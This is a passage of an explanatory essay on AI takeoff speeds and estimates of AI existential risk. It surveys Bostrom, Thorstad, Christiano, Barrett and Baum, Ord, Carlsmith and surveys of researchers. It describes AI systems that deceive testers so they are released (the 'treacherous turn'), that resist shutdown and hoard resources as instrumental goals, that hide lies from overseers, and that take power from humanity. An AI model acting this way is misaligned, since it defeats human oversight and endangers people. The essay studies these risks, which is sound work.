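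Yudkowsky addressed the same problem a year earlier in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he described three possible patterns of returns on cognitive reinvestment. In one, an "intelligence fizzle", each gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power. Engineers could build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it would achieve less than he did because he and others had already made the easier discoveries. Millions of copies would add little, and human workers would still be cheaper.

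In an "intelligence combustion", a single AI is insignificant next to an economy of billions of people. AI does more and more of the world's mental work, and growth speeds up gradually enough that people have some chance to react. Yudkowsky associated this view with Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", one system reinvests its gains quickly enough to leave everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for an intelligence explosion came from human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently did not become drastically harder to improve. But the fossil record shows only the returns evolution got from improving brains, and it is not obvious that engineers would get similar returns from improving AI.

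He also used Fermi's reactor to discuss how long each round takes. About 0.6% of its neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products, and because the reaction could not sustain itself without them, it doubled only every two minutes. With the same multiplication factor of 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that rewrites its own code or rents more computers resembles the faster reaction, while one that has to wait for a new chip factory resembles the slower one, however good its ideas are.

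### Would there be anything left to pick up?

Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance relies heavily on overhangs, existing resources that an AI could suddenly use once it reached human level. In his example, a machine learns to read as well as a ten-year-old but thousands of times faster. Within weeks it has mastered the Library of Congress and knows far more than any person. Hardware could be another overhang. If the first human-level AI ran on a single PC, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much computing power. He also suggests that one missing insight might hold up the field, in which case AI would leap past human level as soon as somebody found it.

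The AI researcher Katja Grace ran an online reading group on the book. In her post on this chapter, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), she set out its argument in ten steps and said she did not think it held. She argued that developers would already have used the overhangs. A machine that could read at enormous speed would have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read well, and cheap hardware would be in use long before AI reached human level. One reader replied that a sub-human system might be unable to read at all and then suddenly become able to, but conceded that this jump would need explaining.

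Later events strongly support Grace on this point. Developers trained language models on a large part of the internet while the models were still well below human level in most respects, and they bought as much hardware as they could afford. Bostrom had already written that the first human-level machine might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers that nobody could cheaply scale up, and he counted this as a reason a slow takeoff remained possible.

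Grace thought the weakest step was the claim that a project would reach the crossover soon after human level. To reach it, the project must supply more of the useful inputs to its own work than the rest of the world does. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Google would get strong feedback only if its products did nearly everything its employees needed. Bostrom shows that investment would rise as AI became more promising, but this happens with many technologies without their outgrowing the world economy.

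This objection is strongest against a small, isolated project and weaker against a company whose product can do research, because that product could take over much of the company's work. Grace's test is still a good one because it lets people measure the crossover by the share of an AI developer's useful work that its own AI does.

### Do ideas get harder to find?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gives the fullest philosophical reply to Bostrom's growth assumptions. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. People catch the easy ones first, so further discoveries get harder. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad says this difficulty lies in the problems themselves and would affect artificial researchers too.

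He adds that a single slow step can hold back a whole process. If a tenth of the work cannot be sped up, making the rest a thousand times faster makes the whole only about ten times faster. That tenth might be mining materials, building factories or generating electricity. Rapid growth also tends to level off. A 1960 model based on past growth predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

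Thorstad's most specific criticism concerns the 18-month example, which Bostrom justified by pointing to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of computing power per dollar. If each doubling took the same effort, then computers became easier to improve in exact proportion to how good they already were. But Thorstad cites economists who found that keeping Moore's law going took an 18-fold increase in research effort between 1971 and 2014.

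The 18-fold figure is weaker evidence against a fast takeoff than it first appears. Research effort doubled about four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Recalcitrance, as Bostrom defines it, still fell steeply, because each year's research added far more transistors than the previous year's. If transistor counts measured intelligence, and chips did the research, growth would still accelerate towards infinity.

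Thorstad's other objection, which is much harder to answer, is that transistor counts do not measure intelligence. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If each doubling of hardware adds a fixed amount of ability, while the effort needed for the next doubling keeps growing exponentially, progress eventually slows.

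However, performance scales can mislead in either direction. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Neither transistor counts nor chess ratings measure how much useful research a system can do, which is the quantity the equation requires. Thorstad has shown that Bostrom did not establish falling recalcitrance, but he has not shown that recalcitrance rises fast enough to prevent an explosion.

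*Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, responds to Thorstad and other sceptics with evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model of the conditions under which explosive growth would occur. It concludes that the hypothesis still deserves serious attention, a more modest claim than Bostrom's view that a takeoff would probably be explosive. The dispute now depends largely on measurements of the returns to AI research, which hardly existed in 2014.

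### Christiano's case for continuous progress

Christiano, whose economic test for a slow takeoff appears earlier, agrees that AI will eventually make growth extremely fast, but disagrees about what comes just before. In his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, he argued that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a technology before a better one, so AI that can make the economy grow by perhaps 50% in a year should come before AI that can double it. He expected the first to precede the second by years, rather than months or decades.

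Christiano did not think the comparison of humans with chimpanzees counted against a slow takeoff. Evolution was not selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, so that ability could appear abruptly as a side effect. AI developers, however, try to make useful systems at every stage, so they would notice and exploit a modest improvement long before it became a large one. This is a good reason to expect fewer surprises, though it assumes that developers know what to optimise for and can spot small gains.

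Christiano and Bostrom disagree less than their labels suggest. AI Impacts notes that the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous, and a gap of a few years counts as slow for Christiano but moderate for Bostrom. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten.

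Bostrom's and Christiano's views differ in practice mainly in what the world would be like when the first superintelligence arrives. If Christiano is right, governments and rival companies will already have powerful AI of their own, and many people will have noticed what is happening. In Bostrom's fast takeoff, people would face the leading system with little more than today's tools.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

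Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century to estimate how large a lead one project might have over another. The Soviet Union put a person into space one month before the United States did. The United States was four years ahead with the atomic bomb and five years ahead with missiles that carry several independently targeted warheads. Such leads are longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one. He infers that two projects would almost never go through a fast takeoff at the same time, though several would probably overlap in a slow one.

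A moderate takeoff may or may not give the leading project a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. If a system takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, the leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. The seemingly modest initial lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage because growth is fastest at the end. If growth were steadily exponential instead, the leader would stay ahead by a constant ratio.

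Rivals can copy a project's ideas, poach its staff or spy on it. Bostrom thinks an AI could guard its secrets better than a company can, since its parts would have no interests of their own and no employee could leak its secrets. He also expects governments to seize or shut down a project if they see a takeoff coming, but he doubts they will recognise one in time.

A power with a decisive advantage may choose not to use it. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favoured threatening or launching a first strike to stop others from getting them. The government instead proposed in 1946 to place nuclear technology under an international agency, which Stalin refused. Bostrom thinks an AI might be less restrained. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI that valued each additional unit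 of resources as much as the last might accept gambles that a state would refuse. It could then form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

### What a superintelligence would want

A singleton could be good for people if it had the right goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already given two reasons to doubt that it would have them by default. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. A very intelligent machine could therefore have counting grains of sand as its only final goal.

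Bostrom grants some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers object that a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that a system could lack full rationality in that sense and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

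*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, criticizes the book for never defining "final goals". The omission matters because Bostrom answers some objections by imagining stable goals that override everything else. His argument applies less well to a system whose aims change with its instructions.

The thesis is also only about what is possible. Bostrom makes it a reason for fear by adding that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is much easier to build into a machine than concern for human welfare. This claim looked more plausible in 2014 than it does now that developers train models on human writing and judgments. Training can still produce aims that differ from what the developers wanted, and the argument requires only that the difference be large enough to matter.

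The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five:

- staying in existence, because an agent that no longer exists cannot work towards its goal
- keeping its present final goals, because a future self with different goals would not pursue them
- becoming more intelligent
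- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

Bostrom builds on two 2008 papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who called such tendencies "basic drives". The thesis does not require an AI to have emotions or a will to live. An AI could protect itself from shutdown as a means to some other goal, much as people file tax returns to stay out of trouble.

The thesis has exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust its promises, and one that faced equally powerful rivals might gain little by trying to expand. Bostrom thinks a singleton would have the strongest reason to expand, since no rivals could stop it. Even an AI that cared only about one small region could use the resources of distant stars to defend it.

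Bostrom combines these claims to argue that the first superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. It may be able to shape the future alone, its final goal may have nothing to do with human welfare, and it would have reasons to gather resources without limit and remove threats. People are a possible threat, and their bodies, food and land are resources. Bostrom calls catastrophe a plausible default, meaning what would happen without a special effort to prevent it, and he acknowledges that parts of the argument are unresolved.

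Bostrom argues that testing an AI before letting it act freely may not reveal whether it is safe. In the scenario he calls the "treacherous turn", a sufficiently clever AI with harmful goals would behave well during testing because good behaviour would get it released. He imagines years in which smarter driverless cars crash less and smarter military drones kill fewer civilians. Everyone reasonably concludes that smarter AI is safer, but that conclusion no longer holds once a system is intelligent enough to deceive them. This weakens one advantage of a slow takeoff, because extra years of testing help much less if the tests stop being informative. A slow takeoff still gives people more chances to catch a system that is not good at deceiving them.

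Thorstad says that people who argue that AI poses an existential risk have more to prove if they don't assume an intelligence explosion. They must show how AI could come to dominate the world even though rivals had time to respond, and how systems with more ordinary powers could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it.

### Reception and later changes

Bostrom had discussed his ideas with many of the people who later reacted to them. His acknowledgements include Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates said early in 2015 that he too was concerned about superintelligence. In January 2015 Musk, Hassabis, Russell and Stephen Hawking signed an open letter calling for research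 to make AI robust and beneficial. The letter was much milder than the book, which helped it attract researchers who doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely.

Others thought the subject was a distraction. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellows of the main American AI society. Of the 80 who replied, about two thirds expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away and a quarter thought it would never come. Etzioni took this to mean that experts did not see a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. They were right about the survey, and a distant date would not have contradicted Bostrom, who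 had said that his argument did not assume a breakthrough was close.

Economists and philosophers engaged more with the growth argument. In his review of the book, Hanson again doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. According to Grace's summary, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes. Thorstad says the idea of an intelligence explosion helped move charitable money from global health towards preventing AI catastrophe.

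Bostrom's emphasis has since shifted. His 2024 book *Deep Utopia* is about what people would do with their lives if superintelligence went well. In a 2026 working paper, he compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die without the medical advances it might bring. Considering only the interests of existing people, he found that even a high risk of catastrophe could often be worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Such a pause is possible only if people can stop partway through a takeoff, and in the fast takeoff he described in 2014, they might not notice that it had begun.

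## Fault trees, Ord's one in ten and Carlsmith's six premises

Bostrom's case for catastrophe is a chain of claims about takeoff, goals and power, and he never said how likely the whole chain was. Later analysts tried to make this kind of argument easier to check. Some drew it as a diagram, and others estimated the probability of the catastrophe or of each step leading to it.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

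*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a method from engineering. AND and OR gates connect the catastrophe at the top of the tree to its causes in the layers below. Barrett and Baum both worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and had already studied accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

In their tree, a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

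- superintelligence can arise from an AI takeoff
- people create a "seed AI" that can begin improving itself
- containment fails, so that the resulting superintelligence gains a decisive advantage
- human attempts to make its goals safe fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals

An AND gate joins the six conditions, so blocking any one of them prevents this catastrophe. A review board that stopped every dangerous project would be enough, even if nobody worked out how to give an AI safe goals. Some conditions have branches of their own. For example, engineers could create a seed AI by inventing a new design or by copying a human brain, which requires scanning the brain, turning the scan into a digital model and running the model.

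Takeoff speed is part of the containment branch. Barrett and Baum distinguish a hard takeoff, which is too fast for people to intervene, from a soft one, which leaves them time. In a soft takeoff, trainers could steer the AI's goals with rewards and punishments, whereas in a hard takeoff safety would depend entirely on what the designers built in before launch. An AI built earlier would run on slower computers and so might take off more slowly, but its designers would have had less time to make it safe.

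The gates in a fault tree matter as much as the events they join. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either the limits on takeoff or the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but then say that both must fail. Only the second version makes sense, because a superintelligence that stays contained has no decisive advantage. If each safeguard independently had an even chance of failing, the chance of overall failure would be 75% under the first version and 25% under the second.

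Sometimes nobody knows whether a fault tree should use an AND gate or an OR gate. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of measure that designers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI changes itself, openness to training during takeoff, and anything else that might help. One measure may be enough, since an AI that accepts training may not need safe goals at the start, or all four may be necessary, since safe goals are useless if they don't last. Barrett and Baum labelled this gate "AND/OR?". Better estimates for the individual measures would hardly help until someone worked out which gate applies. If each measure had an independent 50% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure would be 6% if one success is enough and 94% if all four must succeed.

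They put no probabilities in the tree because they thought many of the inputs were too uncertain to estimate without much more research, though they hoped others would do it. Even without probabilities, the tree could show where people disagree, what early events to watch for and which part of the problem each safeguard addresses. Its main limitation is that every route to catastrophe involves recursive self-improvement and a decisive strategic advantage. They also assumed, for the analysis, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, though they knew this was contestable.

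### Ord's table

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, gave his best numerical guesses at the chance that various hazards would cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
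| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All hazards, including others not shown | 1 in 6 |

Ord based his AI figure on judgment, unlike his asteroid figure, which comes largely from astronomical records. He started with a chance of about one in two that AI would outperform people at almost every task within the century, which he took to be the overall expert view. To arrive at one in ten, he must have put the chance of catastrophe, given such AI, at about one in five. Surveys of researchers offer some support for the one in two, but the one in five is Ord's own assessment of the scenario that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had described.

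Ord's figure for nuclear war is low compared with his figure for AI because his table estimates the risk of existential catastrophe, not mass death. He knew of no scientifically established way that an all-out war with existing arsenals could kill everyone, and no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation.

Ord warned readers not to treat his numbers as precise or completely objective, and said he meant them to show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post, quotes these caveats and adds that people might still anchor too strongly on the figures. That seems a fair worry, because "one in ten" is much easier to remember than the caveats. If each estimate could be several times too high or too low, the table supports ranking AI above asteroids, but not above engineered pandemics, whose estimated risk is a third as large.

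He also argued that someone who put the AI risk at one in 100 would not be very far from his own view. That person would move to one in ten after seeing evidence eleven times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. He thought either figure would make AI a global priority, which follows if a 1% chance of losing everything deserves a large response.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of his risk estimates for climate, nuclear war, pandemics or AI had moved very far. Climate risk was down and nuclear risk was up, but the changes in AI pointed both ways. When he wrote the book, the leading AI systems were game-playing agents that knew nothing of human values. Language models had since read vast amounts of human writing, so the difficulty was now making them care about ethics rather than teaching them about it. He also thought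 they might level off near human ability, because they learned from text written by people. More worryingly, the largest technology companies had begun to race one another. Some of his reasons for comfort about language models have since weakened, as developers have turned the models into agents and used new kinds of training to push them past human ability in some fields.

### Carlsmith's six premises

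Ord's one in ten gives a sceptic little to dispute, because the number doesn't show most of the reasoning behind it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to make that reasoning explicit in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that his team summed up the hypotheses it was investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Davidson's work on takeoff speeds came under "fast" and Carlsmith's report under "bad".

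*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which it calls APS systems. Advanced means that they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. Planning means that they make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. Strategically aware means that this model is good enough to show what they could gain by having power over people. An APS system need not be a superintelligence, because it can be worse than people at many other things.

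His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
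| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises.

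Carlsmith's list is more like an event tree than a fault tree. An event tree, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains, starts from an initial event and follows what happens as each safeguard succeeds or fails. Carlsmith's premises trace only the branch on which everything goes wrong.

The least obvious step in the argument is that people would deploy a system that might turn on them. Carlsmith imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees much cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory, where they solve problems in return for food. The chimpanzees don't care about people, but they can design vaccines. In a pandemic, somebody would want to use them, and anyone who refused might lose out to competitors who didn't. People could deploy APS systems for the same reasons, even if they suspected a problem. Carlsmith still gave his alignment premise a probability of only 40%, partly because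 testing might expose dangerous systems and training against visible power-seeking might work quite well.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%, but gave no new figures for the individual premises. Doubling the probability of the alignment premise to 80% would by itself produce such a change. The first two premises have also become more likely since then, because companies now compete to build and sell capable AI agents. Setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives 9.9%. When he left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to work on the character of Anthropic's model Claude, he wrote that he was still substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at the company.

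Carlsmith's original figure is lower than Ord's, even after allowing for their different dates. Dividing his 5.1% by the 65% chance of APS systems gives a risk of about 8% if such systems exist, while Ord's estimate is roughly 20% once human-level AI exists. The two kinds of AI aren't quite the same, but the gap suggests that Carlsmith was then more optimistic about what people would do once the dangerous systems arrived.

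### How little the argument depends on a fast takeoff

In Barrett and Baum's model, catastrophe requires recursive self-improvement. Carlsmith does not assume recursive self-improvement, a fast takeoff, a sudden jump in ability, an intelligence explosion or one project far ahead of the rest. He thinks each would make a difference, but that serious danger could arise without any of them.

He is concerned with whether people stay in control, however many AI systems are involved. Chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no single person rules it. If most of the capable systems sought power in unintended ways and also drove most of the world's science and economic growth, people would be in a precarious position, even if those systems competed with one another and had taken decades to develop.

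Speed does affect how long people have to learn from "warning shots", in which weaker systems misbehave and are caught, but Carlsmith doubts time alone would be enough. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what their overseers will notice, so warning shots could become rarer while the underlying problem remains. Some developers may also carry on despite the warnings, just as emissions remain a problem today even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

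A slow takeoff should therefore lower the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises, but not to zero. Carlsmith says that, especially in slower scenarios, a trillion dollars of damage might never grow into total disempowerment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed the report, was more confident that it wouldn't, and gave the fifth premise a probability of only 20%. He thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily unless AI improved explosively or deceived them in a coordinated way for a long time.

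### Would AI systems want that much power?

David Thorstad reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the probability of the alignment premise at 0.1%, the disempowerment premise at 0.5% and the whole argument at 0.00002%. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) sets out his philosophical objection in full.

Thorstad grants that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, but he argues that the agent won't necessarily pursue it, because agents care about several things at once. Money would help him get much of what he wants, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument for catastrophe requires that many AI systems would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to get it. Some misalignment would also be harmless, as in a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea.

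Thorstad thinks the usual evidence falls short of this. In one experiment, developers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Such agents are very simple, whereas a language model can explain why hoarding keys misses the point. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

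Carlsmith had anticipated this sort of evidence. A strategically aware system would know what answers people want to hear whether or not it shared their values, so a good answer is evidence of understanding more than of motivation. Thorstad is right that Carlsmith's argument needs a reason to expect severe misalignment rather than mild. But the lack of such a reason is not evidence that the chance of severe misalignment is one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues' point about flawed arguments applies here. If there were a 1% chance that Thorstad's reasoning was mistaken, and the risk in that case was Carlsmith's original 5%, this possibility alone would add 0.05 percentage points to the risk, more than two thousand times Thorstad's total.

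### What multiplication does to the answer

The other four premises multiply to about 0.32, so changing only the alignment and disempowerment premises gives these totals:

| | Disempowerment 10% | Disempowerment 40% | Disempowerment 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment premise 10%** | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| **Alignment premise 40%** | 1.3% | 5.1% | 10% |
| **Alignment premise 80%** | 2.6% | 10% | 21% |

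None of these inputs is outlandish, yet the highest result is 64 times the lowest. Carlsmith tried low and high values for all his premises and got results from about 1% to 40%. He added that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

Other people's answers vary even more. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, chose his own probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he then raised to about 4%. Twelve reviewers of the report gave estimates ranging from 0.00002%, from Thorstad, to above 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Most of them gave the incentives premise between 50% and 90%. They disagreed much more about how hard alignment is and whether people could recover from early failures, so the six premises are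 more useful for finding out why people disagree than for deciding who is right.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's do, but it is hard to imagine a world in which three worrying things have already happened and then judge the fourth. Anyone who instead judges each premise alone will put the risk far too low if the premises tend to be true together. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each of four premises has a 90% chance of being true if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each premise taken alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying those gives 6%, but the chance that all four are true is 33%.

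Long chains can also lower an estimate because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step can get no more than 35% from ten steps, even if all ten are practically guaranteed. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. A group of superforecasters estimated it at 1%, but *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* points out that their median answers for the six premises multiply to only 0.2%.

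Soares thought the chain should be reversed, so that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. If survival required six safeguards to work, and each had an 80% chance of working given that the others did, people would have a 26% chance of surviving. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced Carlsmith's report, similarly noted that putting the risk at 5% means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen.

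Carlsmith tested for this bias by rewriting the argument with three premises instead of six, and by asking how likely things were to go well. He still put the risk at about 5%, though he admitted he was used to his original numbers by then. Using fewer premises does not fully remove the bias, since a single broad premise can hide several steps that all have to happen. Asking for both a direct estimate and a step-by-step one at least exposes any inconsistency between them.

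Multiplying probabilities along a chain also leaves out every other route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's figure excludes cases where people use AI to seize power, and it misses some where the AI itself seeks power, such as when someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, estimated a 12% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, with only half of that from loss of control. These numbers are no more certain than Carlsmith's, but they show how much risk an analyst can miss by following only one route.

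### Whose judgment is it?

Carlsmith acknowledged that he discussed AI mostly with friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom were already worried about it. Cremer and Kemp (2021) raise this kind of problem for the study of existential risk as a whole in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the field's methods are not yet fit for purpose and might increase harm, for instance if fear of catastrophe leads to dangerous exceptional measures.

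Cremer and Kemp mainly criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach". In the version republished in 2024, they say that this approach defines existential risk by the loss of enormous future value, and that it rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions. That is, it seeks the greatest total well-being, hopes that technology will take people beyond their biological limits, and gives great weight to the distant future. They argue that most people do not share these values, and that the approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the risks.

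This criticism applies most directly to Carlsmith's last premise, which is more about values than about AI. He gave it 95%, but the superforecasters gave it 40%. Using their figure in his calculation cuts the total from 5.1% to 2.2% without changing any prediction about what AI systems will do. Carlsmith said he was less inclined to defer to forecasters on ethics. That is reasonable, but it supports Cremer and Kemp's complaint, because a forecast that looks technical depends on the forecaster's ethical views.

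There are some good replies to Cremer and Kemp's argument. Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own definition of catastrophe. He objects to AI systems taking power from people before they have made a considered choice, but he doesn't claim that people must keep it forever. Someone can share that objection without being a utilitarian or caring about the distant future. Cremer and Kemp's argument is therefore a stronger objection to tables that rank hazards by lost potential than to the case for preventing an AI takeover.

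Openness is another partial answer. Carlsmith later wrote that his team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that an outsider who did not trust its staff could follow it and point out where it went wrong. Thorstad did that, and he is an editor of the Oxford volume for which Carlsmith prepared a shorter version of the report. But Cremer and Kemp are asking for something closer to a public say in how much risk a company may take, and publishing an argument does not provide that.

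### Pathways in finer steps

More recent work has turned from the total probability to the individual steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that many accounts of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use for decisions such as which safeguards to prioritize or how much risk to allow. RAND's later assessments also describe routes to catastrophe without giving probabilities.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. For each, Chin identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart of how one leads to the next. For weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass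 injury and death. Chin treats the model's ability as the hazard because the same biological knowledge can help a doctor or a terrorist, and because AI companies already test for such abilities.

Breaking a route into smaller steps gives people more places to intervene. A company can check who its customers are, protect a model from theft or test what information it can provide. Multiplying probabilities across so many steps would worsen the bias of long chains, but Chin's flowcharts are useful without an overall probability.

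Chin also separates linear routes, in which one event leads to the next, from non-linear ones. A terrorist attack is mostly linear. In a tightly connected system such as a global supply chain, small failures can interact and spread even when each part seems to be working as intended. The sociologist Charles Perrow called this a normal accident. For non-linear routes, Chin recommends methods that examine the whole system and its feedback loops. A fault tree is a poor fit because the analyst has to identify the failures and how they combine before drawing it.

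## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels, 2022 to 2026

Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates each came from one person. The organisers of the 2008 Oxford conference had informally put the same questions to many people, and researchers have since done this with larger groups, more precise definitions and sometimes prizes for accuracy. The resulting estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from a small fraction of 1% to more than 20%, largely because the questions covered very different events.

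### Surveys of machine learning researchers

AI Impacts surveyed authors from leading machine learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents respectively. It asked them to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, and the median for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% in all three surveys. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance.

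These answers don't depend on a fast takeoff. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

Estimates depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and the median answer was 10%. The more specific event can't be more likely than the general one, so at least one of these medians must be wrong.

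Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens human existence. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part because he thought many questions reflected the perspective of people who already feared extinction. About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 responded, and their expertise in building AI doesn't make them good at predicting its effects on society. The surveys are good evidence that concern extends well beyond a few philosophers, but much weaker evidence that the risk is 5%.

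### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, tried to improve on surveys by making people defend their estimates. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other risks, and 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many questions.

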